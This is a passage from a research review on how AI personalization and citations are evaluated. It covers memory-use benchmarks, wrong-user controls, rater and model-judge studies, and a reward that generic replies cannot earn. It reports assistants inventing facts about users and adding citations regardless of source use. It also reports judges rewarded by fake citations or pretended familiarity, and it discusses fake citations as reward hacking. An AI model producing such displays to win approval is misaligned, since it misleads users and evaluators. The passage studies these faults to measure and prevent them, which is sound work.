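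*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from more than a million anonymized social media events, treats phrases like "I know you like X" as a fault in themselves. But it groups them with other forms of over-personalization, such as lecturing the user and revealing sensitive guesses. Adding a memory module increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others. The consistent decline in OP-Bench may therefore depend on its design, which compared having a memory system with having no knowledge of the user at all.

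### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Assistants also fail in the other direction, when a fact should matter and doesn't. In one of their illustrations, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, describe an assistant that stores a user's peanut allergy and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. To find out whether such an assistant has forgotten the fact or failed to apply it, they test the same fact twice, in separate sessions:

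1. The *Know* test asks about the fact directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?"
2. The *Act* test describes a situation in which the fact should matter but doesn't mention it, such as choosing a place and a packing list for a spring picnic.

For the Act test, the same underlying model also answers without any memory of the user. A model judge then decides whether the reply with memory better reflects the preference. The researchers ran 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 fictional people. Each preference appeared in three versions of the conversation: the user stated it outright, revealed it in passing, or left it for the assistant to infer. The *utilization rate* is

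$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{\text{passed both tests}}{\text{passed the Know test}}$$

The best systems acted on at most about two thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 percent when the whole conversation history was in its context, and 54.6 percent with Mem0, a system that extracts and stores individual facts. The systems acted on the smallest share of health preferences, followed by therapy and emotional preferences, which they recalled more often than any other kind.

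This is strong evidence that an assistant can recall a fact without applying it, but it isn't direct evidence that assistants mention facts without using them. An assistant that can name a user's pollen allergy when asked may plan a picnic without mentioning the allergy or accounting for it. To count empty mentions, the researchers would have had to check how many of the failed replies mentioned the user's preference.

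The Act test may also overstate how well assistants use preferences. A reply that began "with your pollen allergy in mind" and recommended the same meadow might convince the judge that it reflected the preference better. Some passes are probably luck. A memory system called Zep passed about 11 percent of the time both when users stated their preferences outright and when they revealed them in passing, even though it could recall 53 percent of the preferences in the first case and only 2 percent in the second. GPT-4o-mini's 16.3 percent therefore looks close to what a system could achieve without using its memory.

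Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but failed to act on it. They first added to the context the conversation that had revealed the preference, which fixed 30.7 percent of the failures. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53.0 percent. In the remaining 16.2 percent, the model still gave unsuitable advice even with the preference stated. Most of the failures therefore arose before the model had a clear statement of the preference to apply. A system that searches its memory by similarity can readily find a conversation about hay fever when the user asks directly about allergies, but it can easily miss that conversation when the user asks about picnics, because the question doesn't much resemble it.

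### Facts the user never supplied

An assistant can also sound well informed about someone by making things up. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models just three facts about each of 150 fictional people. In their opening example, the user is a software engineer who went rock climbing and has a cat that knocked over some coffee. From facts like these, models conclude that the person lives in a minimalist apartment, is probably single and enjoys indie rock.

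A model judge sorted 143,616 claims about the users into four groups. On average, 25.9 percent restated what the user had said, about 32 percent were reasonable inferences from it, 10.5 percent relied on stereotypes, and 31.1 percent had no basis. The last two groups together made up 41.6 percent of claims on average, and at least 35 percent for every model. When a person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, the two agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

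These figures don't show how often assistants invent facts in ordinary use, because some of the tasks made invention hard to avoid. In one, the model had to describe the user's apartment without knowing anything about where the user lived, and 59 percent of the claims went beyond the evidence. When the user asked for help choosing a birthday gift, which is closer to everyday advice, the figure was 27 percent. The model could have asked for more information in either case, but the prompts called for a finished answer.

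The models did not reliably find their own inventions when asked to check their work. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49 percent. Sun and colleagues report that models that flagged fewer of their own inventions tended to make more of them, but with only 12 models, the confidence interval for that correlation includes zero.

Invented facts become harder to detect once an assistant stores them. In a small pilot, the researchers had 12 models each maintain a profile over eight rounds of conversation, and the number of inferred attributes grew steadily for 9 of them. The pilot covered only two fictional people, and its prompt told the models to preserve earlier entries, so the growth may be unusually fast. If an assistant guesses that the officer investigated fraud and saves the guess, a later mention of fraud will match his profile. To catch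 this, a tester has to check whether the claim traces back to something the user wrote.

### Swapping in another person's history

Removing one fact shows the effect of that fact. To test a whole history, researchers often use a *wrong-user control*, in which the assistant answers the same question with someone else's history:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and collect a history for each person who asks them.
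2. Measure accuracy when each person's own history is in the context.
3. Give each person a history from someone else, keeping the question and the model the same.
4. Measure accuracy again and subtract it from the first result.

If accuracy falls when a person's history is replaced with a random one, the usual conclusion is that the model was using what it knew about the individual. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the task is to categorize an article about a parliamentary budget debate, and the person's earlier articles are also about politics. A random replacement might be full of recipes. The swap then changes both the person and the subject, and the change of subject alone may explain the fall in accuracy.

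This was tested on a news task with 323 people and 15 categories. The system compressed six earlier articles into a short numerical summary and supplied it to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rather than to a chat assistant. Each person's history was then replaced with other, increasingly similar histories.

| History supplied | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% | – |
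| Assembled from other people's articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Another person with similar articles | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random person | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None (separately trained model) | 77.1% | 2.3 |

Accuracy fell by 10.1 points when a person's history was replaced with a random person's, but by only 0.9 points when the replacement matched in topic. One of the two confidence intervals for the 0.9-point drop includes zero. The articles' category labels, without their text, reproduced 86 percent of the accuracy gap between a person's own history and a random one. Most of the apparent knowledge of the individual was therefore knowledge of the subjects that person wrote about.

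The bottom row of the table reveals a second problem. A random person's history was 7.9 points worse than no history at all, because it misled the model. The drop in a wrong-user test therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}_{10.1} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{2.3} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{other}})}_{7.9}$$

where *A* is accuracy and the figures don't quite add up because of rounding. More than three quarters of the drop came from the harm done by the wrong history. A tester who omits the condition without a history will mistake this harm for a benefit of the right one.

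A person's own history beat a similar person's by 3.2 points for people whose articles were in the training data, but by only 0.65 points (interval −1.1 to 2.2) for people whose articles were not. Romanova and colleagues therefore recommend testing on new people. When they gave the language model the same histories as ordinary text instead of in compressed form, without training it, a person's own history also beat a similar person's, by 2.3 points.

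A model that picks up someone's usual subjects has still used the history, because replacing the history changes the answer. But it may not have used anything specific to the individual, which is what "given your background" leads a reader to expect. The replacement should therefore match the original in everything except the fact being tested. For the police officer, that could be another retired officer of the same age who differs only in being married. If an assistant addresses the widowed officer's grief but gives the married one the same advice, being widowed had no effect on the advice.

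### Evidence that real histories sometimes help

The wrong-user control has also produced positive results. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a shopping test from the records of a video and shopping platform. Each case contains up to 60 days of a person's activity, a search query, the product they bought, and other products they looked at before deciding. In one experiment with 500 shopping sessions, the researchers paired the purchased product with each rejected one and asked models which the person had bought, so guessing would be right half the time.

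| Model | Query only | Another person's history | Own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 68.5% | 79.5% |

For all three models, the person's own history raised accuracy by at least 10 points over the query alone, while another person's history lowered it slightly. Most of the gap between the two histories therefore came from the real history improving accuracy. Extra text alone can't explain the improvement, since the borrowed histories were the same length as the real ones.

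The researchers report matching the histories for length but not for topic, so the objection from the news task still applies. Someone shopping for face cream has probably looked at skincare before, while a random stranger may not have. The models may have benefited from seeing relevant brands and prices without inferring anything more personal. Testing them with a history from another buyer of similar products would separate these explanations.

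The benefit was also much smaller on a harder version of the task, in which models had to find the purchased product among about 14 candidates. With a vague early query, GPT-5.2 ranked it first 23.8 percent of the time without a history and 25.6 percent with one. With the more precise query that the person typed later, a history raised the rate from 33.4 to 37.4 percent. The low scores are partly due to the task's difficulty, since people who attempted 100 of the vague cases got only 34 percent right. But the models did better when another model first used the history to rewrite the vague query, which suggests that they weren't making full use of the raw records.

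Yang and colleagues scored the choice of product, not whether the model mentioned the history. Their results show that models sometimes use what they know about a person, so personalization is not only a matter of phrasing. It is still unknown whether the replies that mentioned the history were the ones that used it.

### Comparing replies with and without one memory

Testing a single stored fact can connect the two. In ConMem, Zhang and colleagues score a fact by comparing replies to three questions, generated with and without it. One model judge picks the better reply, and a second, the auditor, labels the fact's effect as useful, unnecessary, risky or neutral. The system then totals the points in the table and divides by three.

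| Question | Useful and better | Unnecessary | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact should help | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The fact shouldn't matter | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Circumstances have changed | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Consider the stored fact that the user is a retired police officer. It might improve a reply about applying for part-time security work, for 1 point. When he asks about GDP, the assistant compares it with crime statistics, which the auditor would probably call unnecessary, for −0.5. When he asks for career advice on behalf of his daughter, a nurse, the assistant rightly ignores his own career, for 0. The average is

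$$\frac{1 - 0.5 + 0}{3} \approx 0.17$$

A positive score means that the system stores the fact.

Removing the auditor's check on whether the fact changed the reply lowered the share of storage decisions that matched the users' own from 75 to 55 percent, because the system then credited or blamed the fact whenever one reply happened to be better. Removing the judge of quality lowered the share only to 73 percent.

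The auditor compares only one pair of replies, with no rerun to show how much they would differ by chance. Since it looks for a fact specified in advance, it might also overestimate the effect of a reply that simply names that fact. Zhang and colleagues tested the system's final decisions against users' choices but didn't test the auditor separately on empty mentions.

The system was better at rejecting false facts than facts applied in the wrong setting. It rejected 57 percent of the memories users had turned down as false, 38 percent of those that went beyond what the user had said, and 13 percent of those the assistant had applied out of context. The last figure represents only 4 of 31 cases, but this category is closest to the officer's question about GDP.

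Changing ConMem's penalty for unnecessary personalization from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 had no effect on the results. ConMem stores a fact only if its total score is above zero, so a fact that gains a full point where it helps can still be stored after any of these penalties for appearing where it doesn't help. ConMem can keep some harmful memories out of storage, but the assistant can still mention a useful stored fact in an unrelated answer, such as one about GDP.

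## Testing whether human raters reward the display

A rater who reads "Since you're vegetarian, try mushroom risotto" can't tell whether the user's diet affected the recommendation, but might still prefer this reply to one that only suggests the risotto. To show that raters reward the display, a researcher has to find this preference when the two replies are equally good and the assistant used its context in the same way for both.

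The most direct method is to add or remove the sign of attention, leave the rest of the reply unchanged, and compare the ratings. A cheaper method is to analyze existing votes and estimate how much the sign contributed to them. Citations suit both methods because they are easy to count and remove.

### Estimating a citation's effect on votes

On some websites, a person asks a question, two anonymous assistants answer it, and the person votes for the better answer. Researchers often analyze such votes with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each assistant a strength and can also give a weight to features of the replies:

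$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here *s* is an assistant's strength, *d* is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, and *γ* is the feature's weight. A program finds the strengths and weights that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose supporting citations have a weight of 0.285, the two assistants are equally strong, and reply A is one unit ahead on supporting citations. Its chance of winning is then

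$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.285}} \approx 0.571$$

or 57.1 percent instead of 50. The same advantage would raise an 80 percent chance of winning to about 84 percent. Researchers usually normalize the difference *d*, so one unit is not the same as one extra citation.

Estimating each assistant's strength keeps the regression's weight on citations from rising just because strong assistants happen to cite a lot. The same problem remains among a single assistant's answers. If a search goes well, the assistant may write a better answer and also have more pages to cite, and the weight on citations will then include some of the improvement in the answer.

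### Votes from the public and from researchers

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public on 13 assistants with web search. To find out whether voters cared what the citations pointed to, they had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with its cited page and mark whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

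Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. They gathered more than 20,000 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. To analyze citations, they sampled 3,000 votes and also had a language model label them. The table shows the weights from both sites and the chance that a reply one unit ahead would beat one from an equally strong assistant.

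| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length of reply | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations raised users' preference for a response almost as much as supporting ones did. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway users. Some of the irrelevant citations were also hard to recognize as irrelevant, because the cited page covered a related subject or the claim went only slightly beyond what the page said.

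Reply length could produce the same pattern even if no voter looked at the citations. Longer replies make more claims, so they tend to have more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. Voters preferred longer replies, and the analysis of support doesn't appear to control for length. The researchers call their results correlational.

SciArena's voters seem to have distinguished good citations from bad ones, possibly because they had expertise in the subject and could open the sources. It may also have helped that both assistants in each comparison worked from the same 30 passages and that a program put their replies into the same plain format, which left fewer other differences to influence the vote. On Search Arena, each assistant ran its own search. The two results for irrelevant citations also aren't quite comparable, because Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting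 ones, so a strong dislike of contradictions could account for some of the negative weight.

Neither study measured whether an assistant had used its sources, so SciArena shows only that raters prefer correct citations, which may or may not be faithful.

### More sources, but fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and held more features constant. These included the length of each reply and how much of its content was missing from the other reply. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

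$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p* is the share of the reply's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, while four citations to one paper give 0.

Researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose a reply that was one standard deviation higher in diversity, and 3.5 points less likely to choose one that was one standard deviation higher in number of citations. The diversity effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points. Length had no significant effect.

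The negative effect of citation count doesn't necessarily contradict the small positive weight that Zhao and colleagues found in votes from the same site, because the two analyses measure different things. Citing four papers twice each instead of once raises the citation count from four to eight but leaves diversity at 2. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the reply has already cited. The result may therefore mean that researchers dislike repetition, not that they want fewer sources.

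Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions. Diversity raised a reply's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and citation count lowered it by 6.5. Adding the two effects gives a rough estimate that a reply one standard deviation ahead on both would lose about 1.8 points on SciArena but gain about 5 on ResearchQA. Citing more can therefore win or lose votes, even among researchers.

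These results are also correlational, and the study didn't measure whether the citations supported the claims. It therefore can't show whether researchers reward a diverse list of sources for its own sake or because such replies tend to be better researched in ways the controls missed.

### Experiments that attach citations to an answer

An experiment can avoid much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning who sees citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The researchers found these by searching the web for pages related to the finished answer, but for some participants they substituted random pages from earlier participants' questions.

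ChatGPT had already written the answer, so none of the cited pages could have influenced it. The experiment therefore comes close to a direct test of display without use. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation produced most of the gain.

The evidence on random citations is weaker. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, which puts random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.2 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that random citations increase trust, although the researchers state in their summary that they did.

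Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which revealed the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. Trust was lower in the answers they checked. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

The researchers didn't decide who would check the citations, so people may have checked because they already distrusted the answer. Ding and colleagues favor this interpretation over the alternative, that checking exposed the random citations and removed their benefit. They also found no drop in trust on later questions after someone had checked a random citation.

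A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until a participant moved the mouse over the number. Participants checked so few answers that even a large loss of trust in those answers would have lowered the overall average by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to explain most of the 0.27-point gap between random and relevant citations. The gap may be due to chance differences between the people in the two groups. Each person gave ten ratings, and the analysis treated them as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The same problem makes the overall benefit of citations less certain, although that effect is larger.

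*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. The experiment used answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness, and said whether they would share them with a friend.

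References increased trust and willingness to share. The answers were worded identically, so differences between them can't explain this. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, which concerned inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI.

Li and Aral also compared valid references with invalid ones and found no difference in trust. To make the invalid version, they replaced only one reference in each of the answers to seven of the nine questions. They left the references for the other two unchanged because Google's originals already included hallucinated ones. The experiment shows that one bad reference does little damage to trust, but not that people would trust an answer just as much if every reference were false.

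### Noticing a citation is easier than checking it

People may reward citations regardless of quality because they can see a citation at a glance, while checking it means opening a page and finding the relevant passage. This would explain why Ding and colleagues' participants checked so few citations, even though they only had to move the mouse to do so. It would also help explain the stricter standards on SciArena, where voters knew the field and could spot a doubtful citation with less effort.

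Researchers penalize errors that they can see without opening a source. In some ResearchQA replies, a citation number in the text had no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry had no matching number. A reply with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its competitor was 10.1 percentage points less likely to win.

Making errors easier to see can also help ordinary users. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too heavily on an AI search tool when it was wrong, but that color-coded highlighting helped them detect the errors and make more accurate decisions. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the highlighting warned people about the answer instead of making its citations easier to read. A more direct test would show a random half of the raters the cited passage beside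 each claim and measure whether they gave less credit for irrelevant citations than the other raters did.

Rewarding a citation without checking it can be sensible if citations usually accompany good answers. Suppose 60 percent of an assistant's answers rest on a good source. It adds a citation to 90 percent of those answers and to 30 percent of the others. Among answers with a citation, the share that rests on a good source is

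$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 82\%$$

A rater who trusts the citation will usually be right and will save a lot of time. People also trust other sources without checking them. Nelson Liu, a researcher who has studied AI search engines, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that he almost never checks the sources on Wikipedia because he trusts the site. He didn't yet trust AI search in the same way.

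In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) show that accurate notes about answers can help raters recognize the better one. Their 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, then compared them again with truthful notes about the answers' sources or coverage. A weaker answer might carry a warning that it had "no traceable origin". The workers chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Without the notes, they often preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or offered more practical advice.

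The notes stated outright which answers had weaknesses, so they were more informative than an ordinary citation. The study also included no misleading notes, which might have steered people toward the worse answer just as effectively. Its results support relying on a sign when something ensures that it is accurate.

If the assistant in the example starts adding citations to 90 percent of its weaker answers as well, the share of cited answers that rest on a good source falls from 82 to 60 percent, the same as for all its answers. A citation then no longer indicates whether an answer rests on a good source, but a rater who hasn't noticed the change will keep rewarding it. Some assistants' citations may already fail to indicate whether the assistant used the documents. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the four models that cited regularly did so about as often when they answered from memory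 as when they followed the documents.

Some kinds of display may also be easier to check than others. Zhang, Liu and August found that human ratings barely changed when a reply named a fact about the user. Raters may be able to tell from the reply alone whether "given your interest in cycling" leads to any advice about cycling, while checking a citation requires them to look outside the reply. If so, people may reward other signs of attention less than findings about citations suggest.

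### Judges that can't open the sources

A model judge without web access cannot check a source. Hou and colleagues gave four open models the pairs of replies that the researchers had compared and asked the models to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations". The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a SciArena reply's chance of winning when the reply was one standard deviation ahead on that feature. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

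| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Content missing from the other reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models' votes favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers' votes did. The models' votes also depended more on differences in content, perhaps because they were more consistent. Relative to content, diversity affected Gemma's and Qwen's votes about as much as the researchers', but it affected Llama's and Skywork's considerably more. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, voted strongly against large numbers of citations and showed no preference for longer replies.

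On ResearchQA, none of the models significantly penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list, although the researchers did. The models could have found these errors without opening a source, so the effort of checking sources can't fully explain why they didn't penalize them.

Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists in the ResearchQA replies while leaving the text and its numbered citations unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four judge models less likely to choose the reply, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Reassigning the web addresses, so that the links would send a reader to the wrong pages, had a much smaller effect of 2 to 4 points, which was significant for only two models.

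The judges also penalized incorrect past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A future year is the more obvious mistake, since nobody can cite a paper that hasn't appeared yet. This result makes it doubtful that the judges were mainly checking whether the references were valid.

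## Testing whether model judges reward the display

When a model judge gives false credit for a sign of attention alone, the error can affect far more replies than one human rater's habits do. A model judge is also easier to test than a person, because a tester can run it on the same reply hundreds of times with only one phrase changed.

### Adding only the display

The tester takes a finished reply, adds a sign of attention, and leaves the rest alone:

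1. Collect replies to varied questions and have the judge score each one.
2. Make a second version that adds only the display. This could be a citation to a book that doesn't exist, "knowing how you like to do things" when the assistant knows nothing about the user, or "I've checked this against all your instructions" when it hasn't.
3. Make a third version that adds a neutral phrase of the same length.
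4. Have the judge score every version several times, in separate sessions.
5. Subtract the average score of the third version from that of the second.

The neutral phrase matters because some judges favor longer replies. Suppose the original replies average 7.0, the replies with a neutral phrase 7.2, and the replies with a fake citation 7.6. The citation then adds 0.4 points rather than 0.6, because a neutral phrase alone adds 0.2. If the judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring them, the tester should show each pair in both orders. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that six judges changed their verdicts in 17 to 43 percent of comparisons when the order of the two answers was swapped.

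To test whether a judge rewards the display of attention, the added text must not improve the reply. A real citation gives the reader something to open, so the reply might deserve a higher score. A false citation avoids this problem, but a careful judge should take points off for a false statement. The test then measures the reward for the appearance minus the penalty for the falsehood, and a result of zero could mean that the two cancel out. A second test can help by adding a phrase that is true but doesn't improve the reply, such as "since you're vegetarian" in a reply that already recommended mushroom risotto.

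In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, score them from 1 to 10. One edit appends a statement that the response "has been carefully revised", which resembles a claim of compliance, and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Another inserts a plausible academic citation, but this edit is less controlled because a language model chose where to put the citation.

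Many of the edits didn't change the score. Cues meant to make an answer look worse, such as a label attributing it to GPT-2, led to large penalties, while flattering cues had a narrower range of effects. A tester should therefore average over all the replies, including those whose scores didn't change.

Xu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three open judges and found a direction in which it shifts when a cue alters the score. Pushing the activity in that direction while the judge read an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and pushing it the other way on an edited answer restored the original one. Random pushes of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the shift can cause biased scores. However, the researchers took their clearest examples from cases where a cue had lowered the score, so the result is better evidence about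 penalties than about rewards for citations.

### Fake citations

Ye and colleagues ran an early version of the citation test. They had a language model invent a source for one of two answers, then checked whether the judge's choice changed. As a control, they also repeated comparisons without any edit. The last column shows the difference between how often the choice changed with the invented source and how often it changed without an edit.

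| Judge | Verdict changed after fake citation | Verdict changed on a rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 point |

The citation test used 150 comparisons, so the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance. For the other four judges, the fake citation clearly affected some verdicts. These rates count changes in either direction, so they don't show by themselves that the citation helped. The researchers' case studies suggest it did, because the judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones, in their written reasons. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations.

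All six judges are now obsolete, and later results don't suggest that adding a citation reliably makes judges favor a reply. On SciArena, two of the four judges that Hou and colleagues tested were less likely to choose a reply with more citations when the variety of sources was the same.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) studied how citations affect models when they answer questions, rather than when they judge replies. They gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none, and measured how often each model's answers contained false information. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised this error rate in all seven models. The increases included 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19.6 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

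Fabricated citations lowered the error rate on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini. These three models made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as would happen if the citations made them reject more claims of both kinds. In three other models, errors rose on both true and false claims. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so those errors don't come only from models spotting a fake.

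The error label doesn't separate a model that denied a true claim from one that accepted the claim but made something up about the source, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with whether the model accepted the claim. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a judge will always count a citation in a reply's favor.

The judge's task probably matters as well. Ye and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in judging prompts, both identified the fake authority in 84 percent of cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a program looks up each citation and a model judge reviews those that the program couldn't confirm. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the program and called a citation real, and in 48 of the 60 cases where it called a citation fabricated. Most of its mistakes were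 therefore rejections of real citations. The system still missed 22 percent of fabrications. Only 12 of 20 verdicts were correct among the citations that the program had passed, which the judge never saw.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge reading only the finished text can't tell whether anyone checked a claim against the literature. The judge may even penalize a research idea for citing earlier work and reward one that hides it, presumably because the second looks more original. Giving the judge a search tool didn't remove the problem.

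### Pretending to know the user

An assistant can seem to know someone without having any information about them. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had the model Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 prompts without any information about the users. It answered in three ways: with no special instruction, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answered the same prompts with no special instruction.

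A single judge, gpt-oss-120b, then scored overall quality and personalization. It scored personalization once with no information about the user, once with a list of randomly chosen traits, and once with a description of a fictional person.

| Reply | Quality | Personalization, no user information | Personalization, list of traits | Personalization, fictional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
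| As if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Generic, smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

When the judge had a description of the person, the pretense more than doubled the personalization score, from 0.81 to 1.78. Both scores are very low, and the first is below the stated scale of 1 to 10, so the judge must sometimes have given a zero. When the judge had no information about the user, the pretense raised the score far more, from 1.90 to 8.89, because the judge could only go by how personal the reply sounded.

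Better writing can't explain the increase, since the judge rated the pretending replies lower for quality. But the instruction changed the whole reply, so this isn't a strict test of the display alone. The replies might also have differed in length, warmth or the kind of advice. Warmth alone roughly doubled the score when the judge had no user information, and it did slightly better than the pretense when the judge had a list of traits.

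The bottom row shows a second fault, which is that the judge's personalization scores partly measured general quality. All three versions of the judge rated the smaller model's replies as less personalized, although neither model had any information about the user.

### A reward that generic replies can't earn

Spohn and colleagues address this by making the users' preferences arbitrary and hiding them. Each simulated user has traits that show in their writing, such as being enthusiastic or verbose. Each also prefers certain styles of reply, such as persuasive or casual. A random table links the traits to the preferences, so enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive replies in one run of the benchmark and dislike them in the next.

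Let *a*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the user has trait *i*, −1 if they have the opposite trait, and 0 if the trait plays no part. Let *C*<sub>ji</sub> be the entry in the random table that links trait *i* to style *j*. The judge doesn't rate personalization at all. It gives a score *J*<sub>j</sub>(*y*) for how strongly reply *y* shows style *j*, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\, a_i\, J_j(y)$$

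Now suppose that the assistant wrote the reply without using the user's history. The table was drawn at random, separately from the user, the prompt and the reply, and its entries average zero. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_i\, J_j(y)] = \sum_{j,i} 0 \cdot \mathbb{E}[a_i\, J_j(y)] = 0$$

The first step uses independence to split each average into two, and the second uses the fact that every entry in the table averages zero. The proof holds even if the judge is unfair. If the judge overrates persuasive replies, that error is multiplied by a number that is as likely to be negative as positive.

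For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether enthusiastic users like or dislike persuasion. A reply that scores 9 for persuasiveness earns 9 if they like it and −9 if they don't, so it averages zero. An assistant that has learned which way the coin fell can write that reply if they like persuasion and a flat one, scoring 2, if they don't. It then earns 9 or −2, an average of 3.5.

A positive average shows that the assistant had some information about the table, which it can get from feedback during training, but an average of zero doesn't show that it ignored the user. An assistant that notices a user's enthusiastic writing and adapts to it will still average zero if it has never had feedback on what such users prefer.

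Spohn and colleagues also applied a simplified version to the replies in the table above. For each style, they flipped a coin to decide whether to keep the judge's score *s* or replace it with 11 − *s*. The averages for the four kinds of reply fell between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the expected 5.5. This confirms that pretending to know the user no longer raises the score, but that result was guaranteed because *s* and 11 − *s* always average 5.5. A reply that truly suited its user would also have averaged about 5.5, since the coin flips had no connection to any user.

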